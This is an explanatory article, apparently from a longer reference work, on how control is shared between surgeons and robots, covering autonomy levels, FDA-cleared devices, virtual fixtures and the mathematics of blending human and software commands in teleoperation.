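# Dividing control between humans and robots in surgery and dexterous work

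## What do teleoperation, shared control and autonomy mean?

Surgical robots hold and move instruments inside a patient's body. With most of those on the market, a surgeon controls every movement. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient and moves a pair of handles, and the robot's arms copy the motion. *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a guide from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes such a device as "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". Some research robots, however, have clipped vessels and cut tissue with nobody at the handles. They raise the question of how much the person does and how much the software does, as do robot arms and hands in factories and homes.

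Surgical robots have not become steadily more autonomous. ROBODOC, a bone-milling robot that came into use in 1992, cut the cavity for a hip implant into the patient's thigh bone along a path the surgeon had planned beforehand. In 1993 the FDA cleared AESOP, an arm that holds and moves the camera in keyhole surgery. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, which the FDA cleared in 2000, was less autonomous than ROBODOC. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, a 2021 review by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, calls da Vinci's principle transparent teleoperation, meaning that the instruments repeat the surgeon's movements exactly and the machine makes no decisions. The review regards this as the key feature that got surgical robots through regulatory approval.

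### Removing a gallbladder

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025) estimates that surgeons in the United States remove between 300,000 and 750,000 of them a year. They mostly use keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, with a camera and long thin instruments. The cystic duct connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and the cystic artery brings blood to the gallbladder. The surgeon closes both with clips, cuts them, and peels the gallbladder off the liver.

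The biggest danger is clipping and cutting the wrong tube, usually the main bile duct. Surgeons therefore look for the "critical view of safety" before they clip anything. They free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle around the tubes, and check that only two structures run into the gallbladder. Then they pause and check again. Major bile duct injuries are rare but can be fatal. Abdallah and colleagues report them in about 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones. *Biliary Complications Postlaparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, an earlier review, cites a report in which the primary error was visual in 97% of injuries, and a fault of technical skill was present in only 3%. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety* estimates that in around 10% of patients the surgeon may never get the view and has to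 consider another way to finish the operation.

So moving the clip applier and deciding where the clip goes are separate jobs, and mistakes in the second cause most of the harm. A third job is noticing trouble, such as bleeding, and dropping the plan. When a vessel bleeds, Abdallah and colleagues advise the surgeon to press gauze on the spot for a minute or two, suck the blood away and find the vessel before clipping, rather than clip blindly into the blood.

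| Arrangement | Who moves the clip applier | Who decides where the clip goes | Who notices bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Shared control | Surgeon and software at the same moment | Surgeon, though software may guide or resist | Mainly the surgeon |
| Traded control | Surgeon and software in turn | Whichever has control | Surgeon, who may have to take control back |
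| Supervisory control | Software | Software, within a goal that the surgeon sets | Surgeon, perhaps with an alarm from the software |
| Full autonomy | Software | Software | Software |

### From the surgeon's hands to the software

**Teleoperation** means that a person moves a control device and the robot reproduces the motion. The console may be in the same room (local teleoperation) or elsewhere (remote). *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes two operations in which one senior surgeon at a console used a humanoid robot holding ordinary keyhole instruments to remove the gallbladders of live pigs. No clip applier fitted the robot, so the team moved one of its arms out of the way and clipped the duct and artery by hand. In the second pig, some bile spilled and the liver bed bled; the team dealt with both using suction and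 electrocautery, which seals tissue with heat. UC San Diego's own account, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, credits one of the operations to two robots working side by side. According to the paper, a second robot held the camera and tissue only briefly in the first operation, and a human assistant did most of that work in both.

In **shared control**, the person and the software both shape the robot's motion at the same time. For example, the surgeon might steer the clip applier while the software pushes back as the tip nears the main bile duct. This kind of software boundary is called a virtual fixture, and the rule that sets how much weight each side's command gets is called arbitration. The software can also take over part of the movement. *Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation* (2023) mentions, among other cases, software that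 turns the gripper to suit the object while the person steers everything else. The person and the software can also control separate instruments. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review, lists a system that keeps tissue taut while the surgeon cuts, and a simulation in which mixed teams collided less when people controlled the grippers and software controlled the cautery. Writers use the term loosely. In *Shared-Control Teleoperation Paradigms on a Soft Growing Robot Manipulator* (2021), it covers almost any case of a human and a robot working on a common task, which would include taking turns.

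In **traded control**, the person and the robot take turns. Here the surgeon would clear the triangle, confirm the critical view and press a pedal; the software would then place the clips and return control of the instruments to the surgeon. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) uses the term for a robot that takes over a sub-task and carries it out alone over a stretch of time. The takeover is the moment when the person resumes control. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared shared and traded control on a simulated telepresence robot, a wheeled machine that lets its user look around a distant place. Some users steered together with the software and others pressed a button to take over from it, with similar outcomes. This is weak evidence for surgery, where a mistake during the handover can cause an unintended cut.

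Under **supervisory control**, the software carries out the task while a person sets goals, watches and can intervene. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports a robot that removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits while a surgeon chose each next phase of the operation. The surgeon had to choose because the program meant to recognise the phase from camera images failed with the endoscope (the camera) used on the animals. The paper calls this "shared autonomy" and says it is not full autonomy, but it fits the definition here because the surgeon picked the phase and the software controlled the robot's movements. The roles can also be reversed, so that the software suggests a step but moves nothing. The software in *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026) does this when, shown an exposed duct and artery,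 it proposes clipping as the next step and suction as the second choice.

**Full autonomy** would mean that software does the whole job, including choosing the plan and responding to trouble, with no person needed to watch. Attanasio and colleagues found no relevant example in surgery in 2021. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a da Vinci robot worked "fully autonomously without human intervention" and succeeded on all eight gallbladders tested. These were pig organs outside the body, and the robot did only the clipping and cutting, a sequence of 17 tasks. Kim and colleagues also call this "step-level autonomy", which is more exact. The robot took longer than a surgeon would need, according to *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, in the magazine Cosmos. It still performed well when the team added red dye to imitate blood, but dye changes only how the scene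 looks. The organs had no circulation, so the experiment could not show whether the software would cope with a bleeding vessel. Scales that grade autonomy, usually from 0 to 5, exist partly to distinguish between systems that would otherwise all be called autonomous.

### Sensing, planning and moving

All five arrangements run on the same loop. The robot senses (camera images, the angles of its joints, sometimes forces), something plans the next small movement, the motors carry it out, and the loop starts again. Liang and colleagues measured about 24 milliseconds for one pass on their humanoid. Inverse kinematics, the calculation of which joint angles will put the instrument's tip where the surgeon wants it, took 11 of those milliseconds. The full delay from the surgeon's hand to the robot's was about 156 milliseconds, just above the 150 that earlier studies treat as desirable. Even pure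 teleoperation therefore involves a good deal of software. The instrument has to pivot at the port without tearing the skin, and the port moves as the animal breathes, so the program kept updating its estimate of the port's position. In teleoperation, the surgeon still does the planning in the ordinary sense, deciding which tube to work on and when.

A robot that works alone also has to determine from its sensors whether each movement succeeded. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) defines successful placement of the first clip as a series of movements, any of which can go wrong. The left arm pulls the gallbladder, and the right arm brings the applier to the cystic duct until the jaws surround it. The jaws close and open again, and the clip stays on. The right arm then withdraws, and the left arm eases the tension.

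An *automatic* machine repeats a fixed plan. Attanasio and colleagues explain that it can make small adjustments but fails when conditions vary too much. An *autonomous* machine chooses its action from what it senses and can change the plan. If the duct slips sideways while the applier is on its way, an automatic clipper closes where the duct used to be, while an autonomous one locates the duct again and follows it. ROBODOC was automatic in this sense, although no one steered the cutter. Attanasio and colleagues expected an autonomous machine to need explicit knowledge, such as logical rules about the operation. Newer learned systems adapt without such rules written into them, so it seems better to judge autonomy by how a machine behaves than by what is inside it.

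### Programming by hand, and learning by imitation

The older way to program a robot is to write rules for each step. An engineer specifies how to find the duct in the image, how far in front of it to stop, when to open the jaws, how hard to close them and what to do if the clip falls off. Ji Woong Kim, who led the SRT-H work, told Ars Technica in *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (2025) that earlier surgical robots mostly worked this way, like the arms that weld cars in factories. Anyone can read the rules, and after a failure an engineer can look for the line that caused it. But the engineer has to foresee every variation, which is hard because no two gallbladders look alike.

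In imitation learning, people do a task many times, often by teleoperation, while a computer records the camera images and the movements of the instruments. A neural network then learns to predict the movements from the images. Engineers call the trained controller a policy. Kim's group collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025). Small errors are a problem because a slightly misplaced gripper produces an image that no demonstration contained, and the errors add up over a long task. If each of 17 tasks independently succeeded 99% of the time, all 17 would succeed in about 84% of runs. At 95% per task, that would fall to about 42%. So the group also deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how a person recovered. They also split the controller into two networks. One turns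 camera images into an instruction in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and the other turns the instruction into motion. In one run, the applier reached for both tubes at once and the instruction network corrected it. Demonstrations can also be recorded without a robot. The policy in the rabbit experiment was trained on 849 recordings from a sensor attached to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instrument.

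A vision-language-action model (VLA) applies the same idea to many tasks. It is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "pick up the gauze", into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, then train it on recordings of robots doing many different things, hoping it will handle tasks and objects that were not in its training data. A well-known example is π0, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Surgical researchers have begun to draw on this general-purpose work. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests general-purpose imitation learning on suture following, in which a robot handles the thread while the surgeon stitches, and concludes that this kind of help is feasible.

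Software can also learn to act on camera images by trial and error, rather than by imitation. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced that its software had pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal, guided only by the endoscope's images. The software had practised in a simulator. The university presents it as a possible "third hand" for the surgeon.

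### Why dexterous work is hard

Welding robots have worked without operators for decades, but removing a gallbladder still requires a surgeon, partly because surgery involves contact with tissue. Once a gripper touches something, a position error of a millimetre produces a force, which is hard to judge from a camera image. Sensors in the instrument would help, but Attanasio and colleagues point out that such sensors must either survive sterilisation or be cheap enough to throw away.

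Soft material is harder to plan for than bone, which keeps the shape it had in the scan. That must have helped the milling robots. When the surgeon pulls on a gallbladder, the duct stretches, turns and moves, so a plan made a second ago may already be wrong. Attanasio and colleagues call planning for soft tissue an open challenge. The surgeon also begins to clear the triangle before the artery in it is visible. *Anaotmical variability in the position of cystic artery during laparoscopic visualization* describes how greatly the artery's course, length and position vary between people. A hand that reaches into a bag also has to act on things the camera has not seen.

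A person who teleoperates a humanoid may have to control both hands, the feet and the balance at once. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) warns that they can fail very easily unless software takes on part of the work. Errors also grow along the chain of joints. A long instrument that pivots at the skin acts as a lever, so a small error in locating the pivot becomes a larger one at the tip. When Liang and colleagues commanded their humanoid to draw straight lines with the instrument, it strayed by about 1.3 millimetres. On a circle 80 millimetres across, it was off by about 10 millimetres, compared with roughly 1 millimetre for calibrated surgical robots in clinical use. Their surgeon still finished both operations by watching the screen and correcting the errors.

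## How is a robot's degree of autonomy measured?

Engineers grade autonomy on scales, most of which give each robot a single number, but the scales measure different things. Some are based on who makes the decision, others on who writes the plan or whose hand cuts the tissue. As a result, one review puts da Vinci at level 0 and another puts it at level 1, and bone-milling robots are at level 3 or level 4 depending on who grades them.

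### Ten levels for undersea arms

One of the oldest scales comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer might share a decision. The original table ran to three pages, and later writers usually print a shorter version, roughly like this:

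1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
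10. It decides and acts on everything without regard to the person.

Suppose the decision is where to clip the cystic duct. At level 4, the software marks a spot, and the surgeon places the clip there or somewhere else. At level 5, the robot places the clip once the surgeon approves the spot. At level 6, the robot places it after, say, five seconds unless the surgeon objects. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters when the surgeon is looking elsewhere, because a level 6 robot will then place the clip without waiting for anyone to check the spot.

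The scale suits clear yes-or-no decisions, but it has no obvious place for shared control. A virtual fixture shapes a movement that the surgeon is already making, so it offers no options and needs no approval. The scale also doesn't measure skill, so a household thermostat, which acts without human approval, would score far higher than da Vinci.

### Four functions instead of one number

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces a single autonomy rating with separate ratings for four functions of a job: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each rating ranges from fully manual to fully automatic.

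Rating the automation of decisions and actions separately distinguishes machines that would both get a middling score if the two were averaged. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser follows a programmed sequence, so the action is highly automated but the decision-making is not. Software that recognises an exposed duct and artery and proposes clipping them, but moves nothing, has the opposite profile.

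The level of automation also affects the people involved. Researchers had traditionally assigned each task either to the person or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels in between as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what was happening. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise wanted designers to judge a level by its effects on people's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it.

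It is less clear that anyone can predict those effects from a level. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted the field to move away from artificial laboratory situations and study the problems that designers of real workplaces face. If they are right, a level describes the machine better than it predicts what the surgeon beside it will do.

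Medical standards bodies also split autonomy into functions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included the term "degree of autonomy" in its 1994 vocabulary of robots. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports that a proper definition came only decades later, in IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment. According to the paper, an assessor looks at who or what performs four functions: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it.

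For a clip, generating means finding the places where it could go, selecting means choosing one of them, and executing means carrying out the movement. Monitoring includes checking that the clip holds and that nothing is bleeding. Parasuraman and colleagues don't list monitoring separately among their four functions, but it matters a great deal in surgery because a person or machine has to notice when the plan is failing. Asking who or what performs each function produces a profile rather than a grade. A profile is harder to put in a headline or a regulation, and Nagy and Haidegger present the six-grade scales as a simplification of it.

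### Levels 0 to 5 for medical robots

Most surgical writers now use or adapt a scale from *Medical robotics*, a two-page editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017). They borrowed the idea from the levels for self-driving cars and offered the scale "to stimulate discussions". Most of the twelve authors were engineers or robotics researchers. The editorial reports no test of whether two people would give the same robot the same grade.

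Lee, Baker and colleagues later adapted the scale to surgery in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), drawing on the IEC's four functions and surgeons' comments. The two versions use the same numbers and nearly the same names, but their definitions differ.

| Level | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot follows the user's commands | There is no robot |
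| 1 | The robot guides or assists, and the person has continuous control | The surgeon controls every movement, and the robot may copy, steady or restrict it |
| 2 | A person starts a task and the robot does it | The robot carries out preprogrammed actions, using information the surgeon supplies |
| 3 | The robot generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one | The robot proposes plans for this patient, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out and updates it |
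| 4 | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot selects the plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot can finish without help |
| 5 | The robot can do an entire operation with no human | The robot plans and operates without approval and copes with every emergency |

The clearest step is from level 1 to level 2, which Yang and colleagues describe as a change from continuous to discrete control. At level 1, the surgeon steers the needle through every stitch. At level 2, the surgeon marks where the row of stitches should go, then watches the robot sew and intervenes if necessary.

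The higher levels differ more in decision-making than in movement. A level 2 robot needs the surgeon's plan, while a level 3 robot can propose its own. A level 4 robot makes medical decisions, and Yang and colleagues compare it to a trainee surgeon operating under a senior one. They considered level 5 science fiction in 2017.

People who use the same scale can still disagree about the state of the whole field. Yang and colleagues wrote that some devices and procedures had already reached level 3. Four years later, Attanasio and colleagues used the same levels and concluded that commercial surgical robots were "still solidly resting at Level-0". Their paper isn't fully consistent, because it illustrates level 1 with Mako, a commercial robot for joint replacement.

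A level can also be too coarse for the people who use the machines. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists ten robotic systems for dental implants, all at level 1 or level 2 on Yang and colleagues' scale, and divides level 2 into semi-active and active robots. With a semi-active robot, the surgeon moves the arm into the patient's mouth before the robot starts to drill. An active robot also moves into the mouth by itself, once someone has defined its path in and out. The distinction seems sensible, because an arm moving into a mouth can hit things that a drill already in position cannot.

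### How autonomous are the robots on the market?

Lee and colleagues set out to grade the autonomy of every surgical robot that the FDA cleared between January 2015 and December 2023. They screened 37,981 records from three FDA databases, read 6,445 reports and matched 1,620 of those to 49 robots. They graded each robot by its most autonomous feature.

| Level | Robots | With clinical testing data |
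|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | n/a |
| Total | 49 | 19 |

Of the 49 robots, 86% were at level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement. The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical testing data. The share was higher among the more autonomous robots (six of seven), as it should be, but seven robots are too few to show a policy.

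Several design choices affect the result. A single researcher screened the records and identified the robots. The team used manufacturers' websites as well as FDA documents, and some of the features supporting the higher grades are quoted from marketing material. The definition of a surgical robot excluded radiotherapy and focused ultrasound machines, which need no incision, although some of them follow a programmed plan. By definition, no robot could be graded Level 0.

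Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but the dates in their review support it only weakly. Of the 34 robots first cleared in 2015 or later, four (about 12%) were above level 1, compared with three of the 15 older robots (20%). The older group is not a fair sample, because the review included a robot from before 2015 only if its maker obtained a further clearance afterwards. Still, no new level 3 robot appeared after 2015, so the evidence for a trend is three new level 2 robots, two in 2017 and one in 2023.

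A higher level of autonomy also doesn't necessarily mean more artificial intelligence. Two of the 49 robots had machine learning features in their FDA submissions, and the makers of three others advertised such features only on their websites. TSolution One, the bone-milling robot at level 3, is not among these five. Cirq, one of the two with machine learning in their submissions, is at level 1.

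Lee and colleagues' count stops in December 2023. Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues' more recent list covers a much smaller field but is not limited to the United States. It includes Chinese systems, two research systems and one product expected in 2027. Six of its ten systems are at level 2, a far higher share than Lee and colleagues found. This may be because drilling a planned hole in a jawbone is easier to automate than work on soft tissue.

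### One device, several grades

Three devices show where the scales disagree. Da Vinci copies the surgeon's hand movements. TSolution One plans how to mill the patient's bone, then mills it while the surgeon watches. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and secures the eye, and lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath.

The highest grades for the second and third come from Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, who grade kinds of surgery rather than named products. An asterisk in the table marks a grade that follows from a scale's definitions but that its authors did not assign.

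| Scale | Da Vinci | TSolution One | Laser eye surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 1* | 5* | No level fits* |
| IEC functions | Surgeon generates, selects, executes and monitors* | Software generates, surgeon selects, robot executes, surgeon monitors* | Surgeon generates and selects, laser executes, surgeon monitors* |
| Yang and colleagues, 0 to 5 | 0* | 3* | 2* |
| Attanasio and colleagues, 0 to 5 | 0 | 2* | 2* |
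| Lee and colleagues, 0 to 5 | 1 | 3 | 2* |
| Gumbs and colleagues, 0 to 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The disagreement over da Vinci is about how to define level 0. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots there, even those that scale down the surgeon's hand movements, because the instrument still makes the movement the surgeon wanted. Attanasio and colleagues likewise reserve level 0 for robots whose motion the surgeon alone controls, with no support or constraint. Lee and colleagues define level 0 as surgery without a robot, so every robot is at least level 1. They count teleoperation and the filtering of hand tremor as passive support. Many of the 42 robots at level 1 in the FDA count would drop to level 0 under the older definition, so comparing that 86% with a figure from another review would be a mistake.

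TSolution One's grade depends on which part of its work the grader considers. Lee and colleagues give it a 3 because its software designs a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon can then accept or change. Gumbs and colleagues would presumably give it a 4, since they put active bone milling at that level because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue. A strict reader could argue for a 2. Attanasio and colleagues require a level 3 robot to adjust the plan during the operation, and Lee and colleagues' own definition requires it to constantly monitor the surgery and update its strategies. The features Lee and colleagues list for TSolution One include planning and supervised milling, but not updating the plan during surgery.

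The gap is widest for laser eye surgery, which Gumbs and colleagues place at level 4 because the machine does the cutting. Yang and colleagues define a level 4 robot as one that makes medical decisions, but these lasers carry out a sequence whose parameters a surgeon has set. That fits level 2, in which a person starts a task and the robot performs it. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of autonomy is "programmed rather than learned". They also describe the cardiac pacemaker as level 5 "in all but name", because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. But a pacemaker does one narrow job, and Yang and colleagues' level 5 is a robot that can perform an entire operation.

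The paper's purpose probably explains some of this. Gumbs and colleagues present a French programme for bringing AI into operating theatres, and they argue that medicine has already accepted autonomous devices without calling them that, which high grades help to support. They are right that machines have been cutting human tissue for decades without a person holding the tool. But if the grade is meant to show how much judgement has passed to the machine, Yang and colleagues' criterion is more useful, because a machine can cut very precisely without making any decisions.

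### Does a higher level mean more risk?

Yang and colleagues predict that the risk of a harmful malfunction will rise as human oversight falls and the robot perceives, decides and does more. This encourages the assumption, which many people would already make, that a robot at level 3 is more dangerous than one at level 1.

A level of autonomy describes who does the work but leaves out what the work is. One of the three level 3 robots in the FDA count harvests hair follicles. A teleoperated robot that removes a gallbladder is at level 1 or below, yet a surgeon using it can cut the main bile duct by mistake. Suppose the hair robot spoils 50 follicles in every 1,000, and a surgeon using the teleoperated robot injures the bile duct in one operation out of 1,000. Hardly anyone would call the hair robot more dangerous, even though its error rate is fifty times higher. Lee and colleagues acknowledge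 this limitation, writing that "risk is ultimately procedure-specific". Yang and colleagues also say that level 3 robots in the home and in surgery can raise very different technical and regulatory problems.

These remarks are compatible with their prediction if it concerns one task at different levels of autonomy, rather than different tasks. Even then, the prediction is uncertain. The harm from a robot depends on how often it starts a wrong movement, how often someone stops the movement in time, and how bad the injury is when nobody does. Raising the level of autonomy changes the first two, possibly in opposite directions.

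Software that makes fewer errors than a surgeon can still leave patients worse off. Suppose a surgeon working by hand starts 10 wrong cuts in 1,000 operations and stops 9 of them, leaving one injury. Software starts only 4 in the same number of operations, but the surgeon, who is now just watching, stops 2, leaving two injuries. If the software started only one wrong cut, patients would be no worse off than with the surgeon working by hand, even if the surgeon missed it. The level of autonomy is the same whether the software starts four wrong cuts or one, so to know whether patients are safer, researchers must measure how many errors the software makes and how many the surgeon stops. Yang and colleagues offer no such measurements, which is reasonable in an editorial, but without them their prediction is only a plausible guess.

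Defenders of levels can reply that one number should not be expected to measure everything. Parasuraman and colleagues treated the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its actions as separate considerations when choosing a level. On this view, a designer assesses the risk first and uses that assessment to decide how much to automate. Lee and colleagues also argue that surgeons need rules of practice for each level, regardless of what happens to regulation, because the level determines what the surgeon has to do during the operation.

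Nagy and Haidegger add two more scales, one for the environment and one for the task. They adapted a framework for unmanned vehicles from a working group of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework scores human independence, the environment and the mission separately from 1 to 10. In the surgical version, autonomy runs from 0 to 5, and the environment and the task each run from 1 to 5. On the environment scale, a silicone training model is near the bottom, organs outside the body score 4, and a living body with all its natural movement scores 5. On the task scale, moving pegs on a training board scores 1, suturing scores 4, and stopping acute bleeding scores 5 because it requires medical knowledge and the ability to anticipate what will happen next.

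Grading autonomy and environment separately helps in judging claims about research robots. The robot that clipped and cut on eight pig gallbladders outside the body would be at about level 2 for autonomy and 4 for environment. The same performance in a live pig would get the same autonomy grade but a 5 for environment, and would be much stronger evidence that the robot was ready for patients.

However, the extra scales measure difficulty, so they don't capture danger either. Suturing is rated 4 whether the stitches close the skin or a major artery. Bone is rated 3 because it is a rigid environment, even when the bone is a vertebra with the spinal cord behind it. Estimating risk from Nagy and Haidegger's three numbers would require a fourth for the worst possible outcome.

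For uncrewed boats, the Alliance for Coastal Technologies' *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* separates the level of supervision from the level of autonomy. Supervision may be attended, monitored or independent, and attended means that alert people watch continuously and can act at once. The operator considers the boat's autonomy and the waters it will cross, then chooses enough supervision to keep the risk tolerable. A vessel might need constant attention in a crowded harbour but less on the open sea, even though its software and level of autonomy are the same.

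Surgical scales mostly do not specify how closely the surgeon must supervise. Lee and colleagues note that the surgeon may supervise at any level of autonomy, so a robot can be graded level 2 whether the surgeon has a foot on a stop pedal or is across the room talking to a nurse. For a robot that places clips near the main bile duct, the closeness of supervision could easily matter more than whether the robot is at level 2 or level 3.

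## How can a person and a robot steer the same arm?

Software that shares control of an arm can simply keep the arm out of a few dangerous places, or it can predict what the person is reaching for and do most of the moving. Keeping the arm out requires a map of those places, and helping the person reach a target also requires guessing which target they want. Much of the research on shared control is about making that guess and limiting the damage when it is wrong.

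### Walls made of software

A virtual fixture, the software boundary that resists motion in forbidden directions, usually behaves like a spring. There is no force as long as the instrument stays on the permitted side. Once it crosses the boundary, the motors push back harder the deeper it goes:

force = stiffness × depth past the boundary

If the stiffness is 2 newtons per millimetre, the surgeon feels 2 newtons at one millimetre past the boundary, about the weight of a 200-gram object, and 10 newtons at 5 millimetres. A surgeon who pushes against the boundary with 10 newtons therefore holds the instrument 5 millimetres inside the forbidden region, which could be far enough to injure a bile duct. Engineers can make the spring stiffer, but because the computer recalculates the force in steps, a very stiff spring can make the handle buzz at the boundary. They can also place the boundary a few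 millimetres short of the tissue they want to protect.

Virtual fixtures go back to *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance* (Rosenberg, 1992), a report for the US Air Force. Operators wore an exoskeleton that controlled a distant robot arm, and used it to put pegs into holes. The first fixtures were partly physical. Rosenberg mounted barriers on a board in front of the operators, who could feel them but saw only the distant scene. *Virtual fixtures as tools to enhance operator performance in telepresence environments* (Rosenberg, 1993) combined touch with sound. According to VR & AR Wiki's *Virtual fixture*, a secondary source, the fixtures improved the performance of eight operators by up to roughly 70%. That is the best case from a small experiment, and in at least one later test operators were slower with fixtures on, apparently because they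 moved more carefully.

The virtual wall can act on either the operator's control device or the remote robot. Rosenberg's fixtures acted on the control device, so the operator's hand met resistance. *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted* contrasts this with a design in which the remote robot rejects commands that would take it into the forbidden region. This second design needs no motors in the handles, but the surgeon's hand can keep moving after the instrument has stopped.

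Joint-replacement robots use such a boundary to limit where the surgeon cuts. With Mako, Attanasio and colleagues' example of level 1, the surgeon holds the end of the arm and guides the cutting tool. The boundary surrounds the volume of bone to remove, as set in the surgical plan. The arm follows the surgeon's hand easily inside the boundary and resists at its edge, which helps keep the tool away from the ligaments and other tissue around the bone. The surgeon still decides when to cut, how fast and in what order. If the plan is wrong, or is matched incorrectly to the patient's leg, the boundary will be in the wrong place too and won't protect against the error.

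A wall around the main bile duct would be much harder to build, because the duct moves during the operation and the software would have to keep locating it in the camera image. If the software lost track of the duct, the wall might leave it unprotected or block the surgeon from reaching a bleeding vessel.

Fixtures can also guide the instrument by drawing it towards a path. This only helps if the software has the right path, which in most everyday tasks depends on which object the person wants.

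### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe nearly all such assistance as a weighted average of two commands, which they call policy blending:

command = (1 − a) × human + a × robot

The human command is the movement the person asks for. The robot command is the movement the software would make if its prediction of the person's goal were right. The arbitration weight, *a*, ranges from 0 (plain teleoperation) to 1 (full software control). When *a* is 0.5, if the person commands 10 millimetres to the right and the software commands 10 millimetres forward, the arm moves 5 millimetres in each direction.

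Because the weight can change from moment to moment, the formula covers methods that look different. In a guiding fixture, the software's command is the person's own movement projected onto the path, and *a* corresponds to the stiffness of the guide. A robot that takes over the grasp once it is near the object switches *a* from 0 to 1, which amounts to traded control.

Dragan and Srinivasa also prove that the arm can't get permanently stuck between the two commands, except in contrived cases such as software that always opposes the person with exactly enough weight to cancel their command. Outside those cases, the person can always move the arm, though not necessarily in the direction they want.

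### Inferring the goal

Software can infer a person's goal from their movement instead of asking which object they want. Dragan and Srinivasa say this is often faster than asking and lets people change their minds halfway. Javdani (2017) points out that goals also often form a continuum, such as where to put something down or how big a bite of food to cut, so people can't specify them precisely.

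Their method uses Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each goal was beforehand with how well it explains the movement so far:

P(goal, given the path) ∝ P(path, given the goal) × P(goal)

To work out how well a goal explains the path so far, the software assumes that people move fairly efficiently. It adds the cost of that path to the cost of the best way from there to the goal, then subtracts the cost of the best way from the start to the goal. The result is the excess cost of the person's path if that goal is the true one. The probability of the path given that goal falls exponentially as the excess grows.

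Suppose there are two equally likely goals, A and B, each 10 centimetres from the start, and the penalty for a path is its length. The hand has travelled 6 centimetres and is now 5 centimetres from A and 9 from B.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Path so far | 6 cm | 6 cm |
| Straight line from here to the goal | 5 cm | 9 cm |
| Straight line from the start to the goal | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Excess | 1 cm | 5 cm |
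| Likelihood, exp(−excess in cm) | 0.368 | 0.0067 |
| Probability | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The software can turn these probabilities into a weight by using their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two goals, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Here it is −(0.982 × log₂ 0.982 + 0.018 × log₂ 0.018), or about 0.13 bits. Setting *a* to 1 minus the entropy gives 0.87, so the software's command towards A now has nearly seven times the weight of the person's.

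### When the person wanted B

Now suppose the person wanted B all along, but a bottle stood on the straight line to it. The person swung the hand around the bottle, which happened to bring the hand near A, and is now turning towards B. The calculation leaves out the bottle, so the detour looks the same as a reach for A, and the software still gets 87% of the weight.

If the hand has moved in a straight line so far, with A and B on opposite sides of that line, the directions to the two goals are now about 150 degrees apart. The person commands one centimetre towards B and the software commands one centimetre towards A. The arm moves about three-quarters of a centimetre, almost straight towards A.

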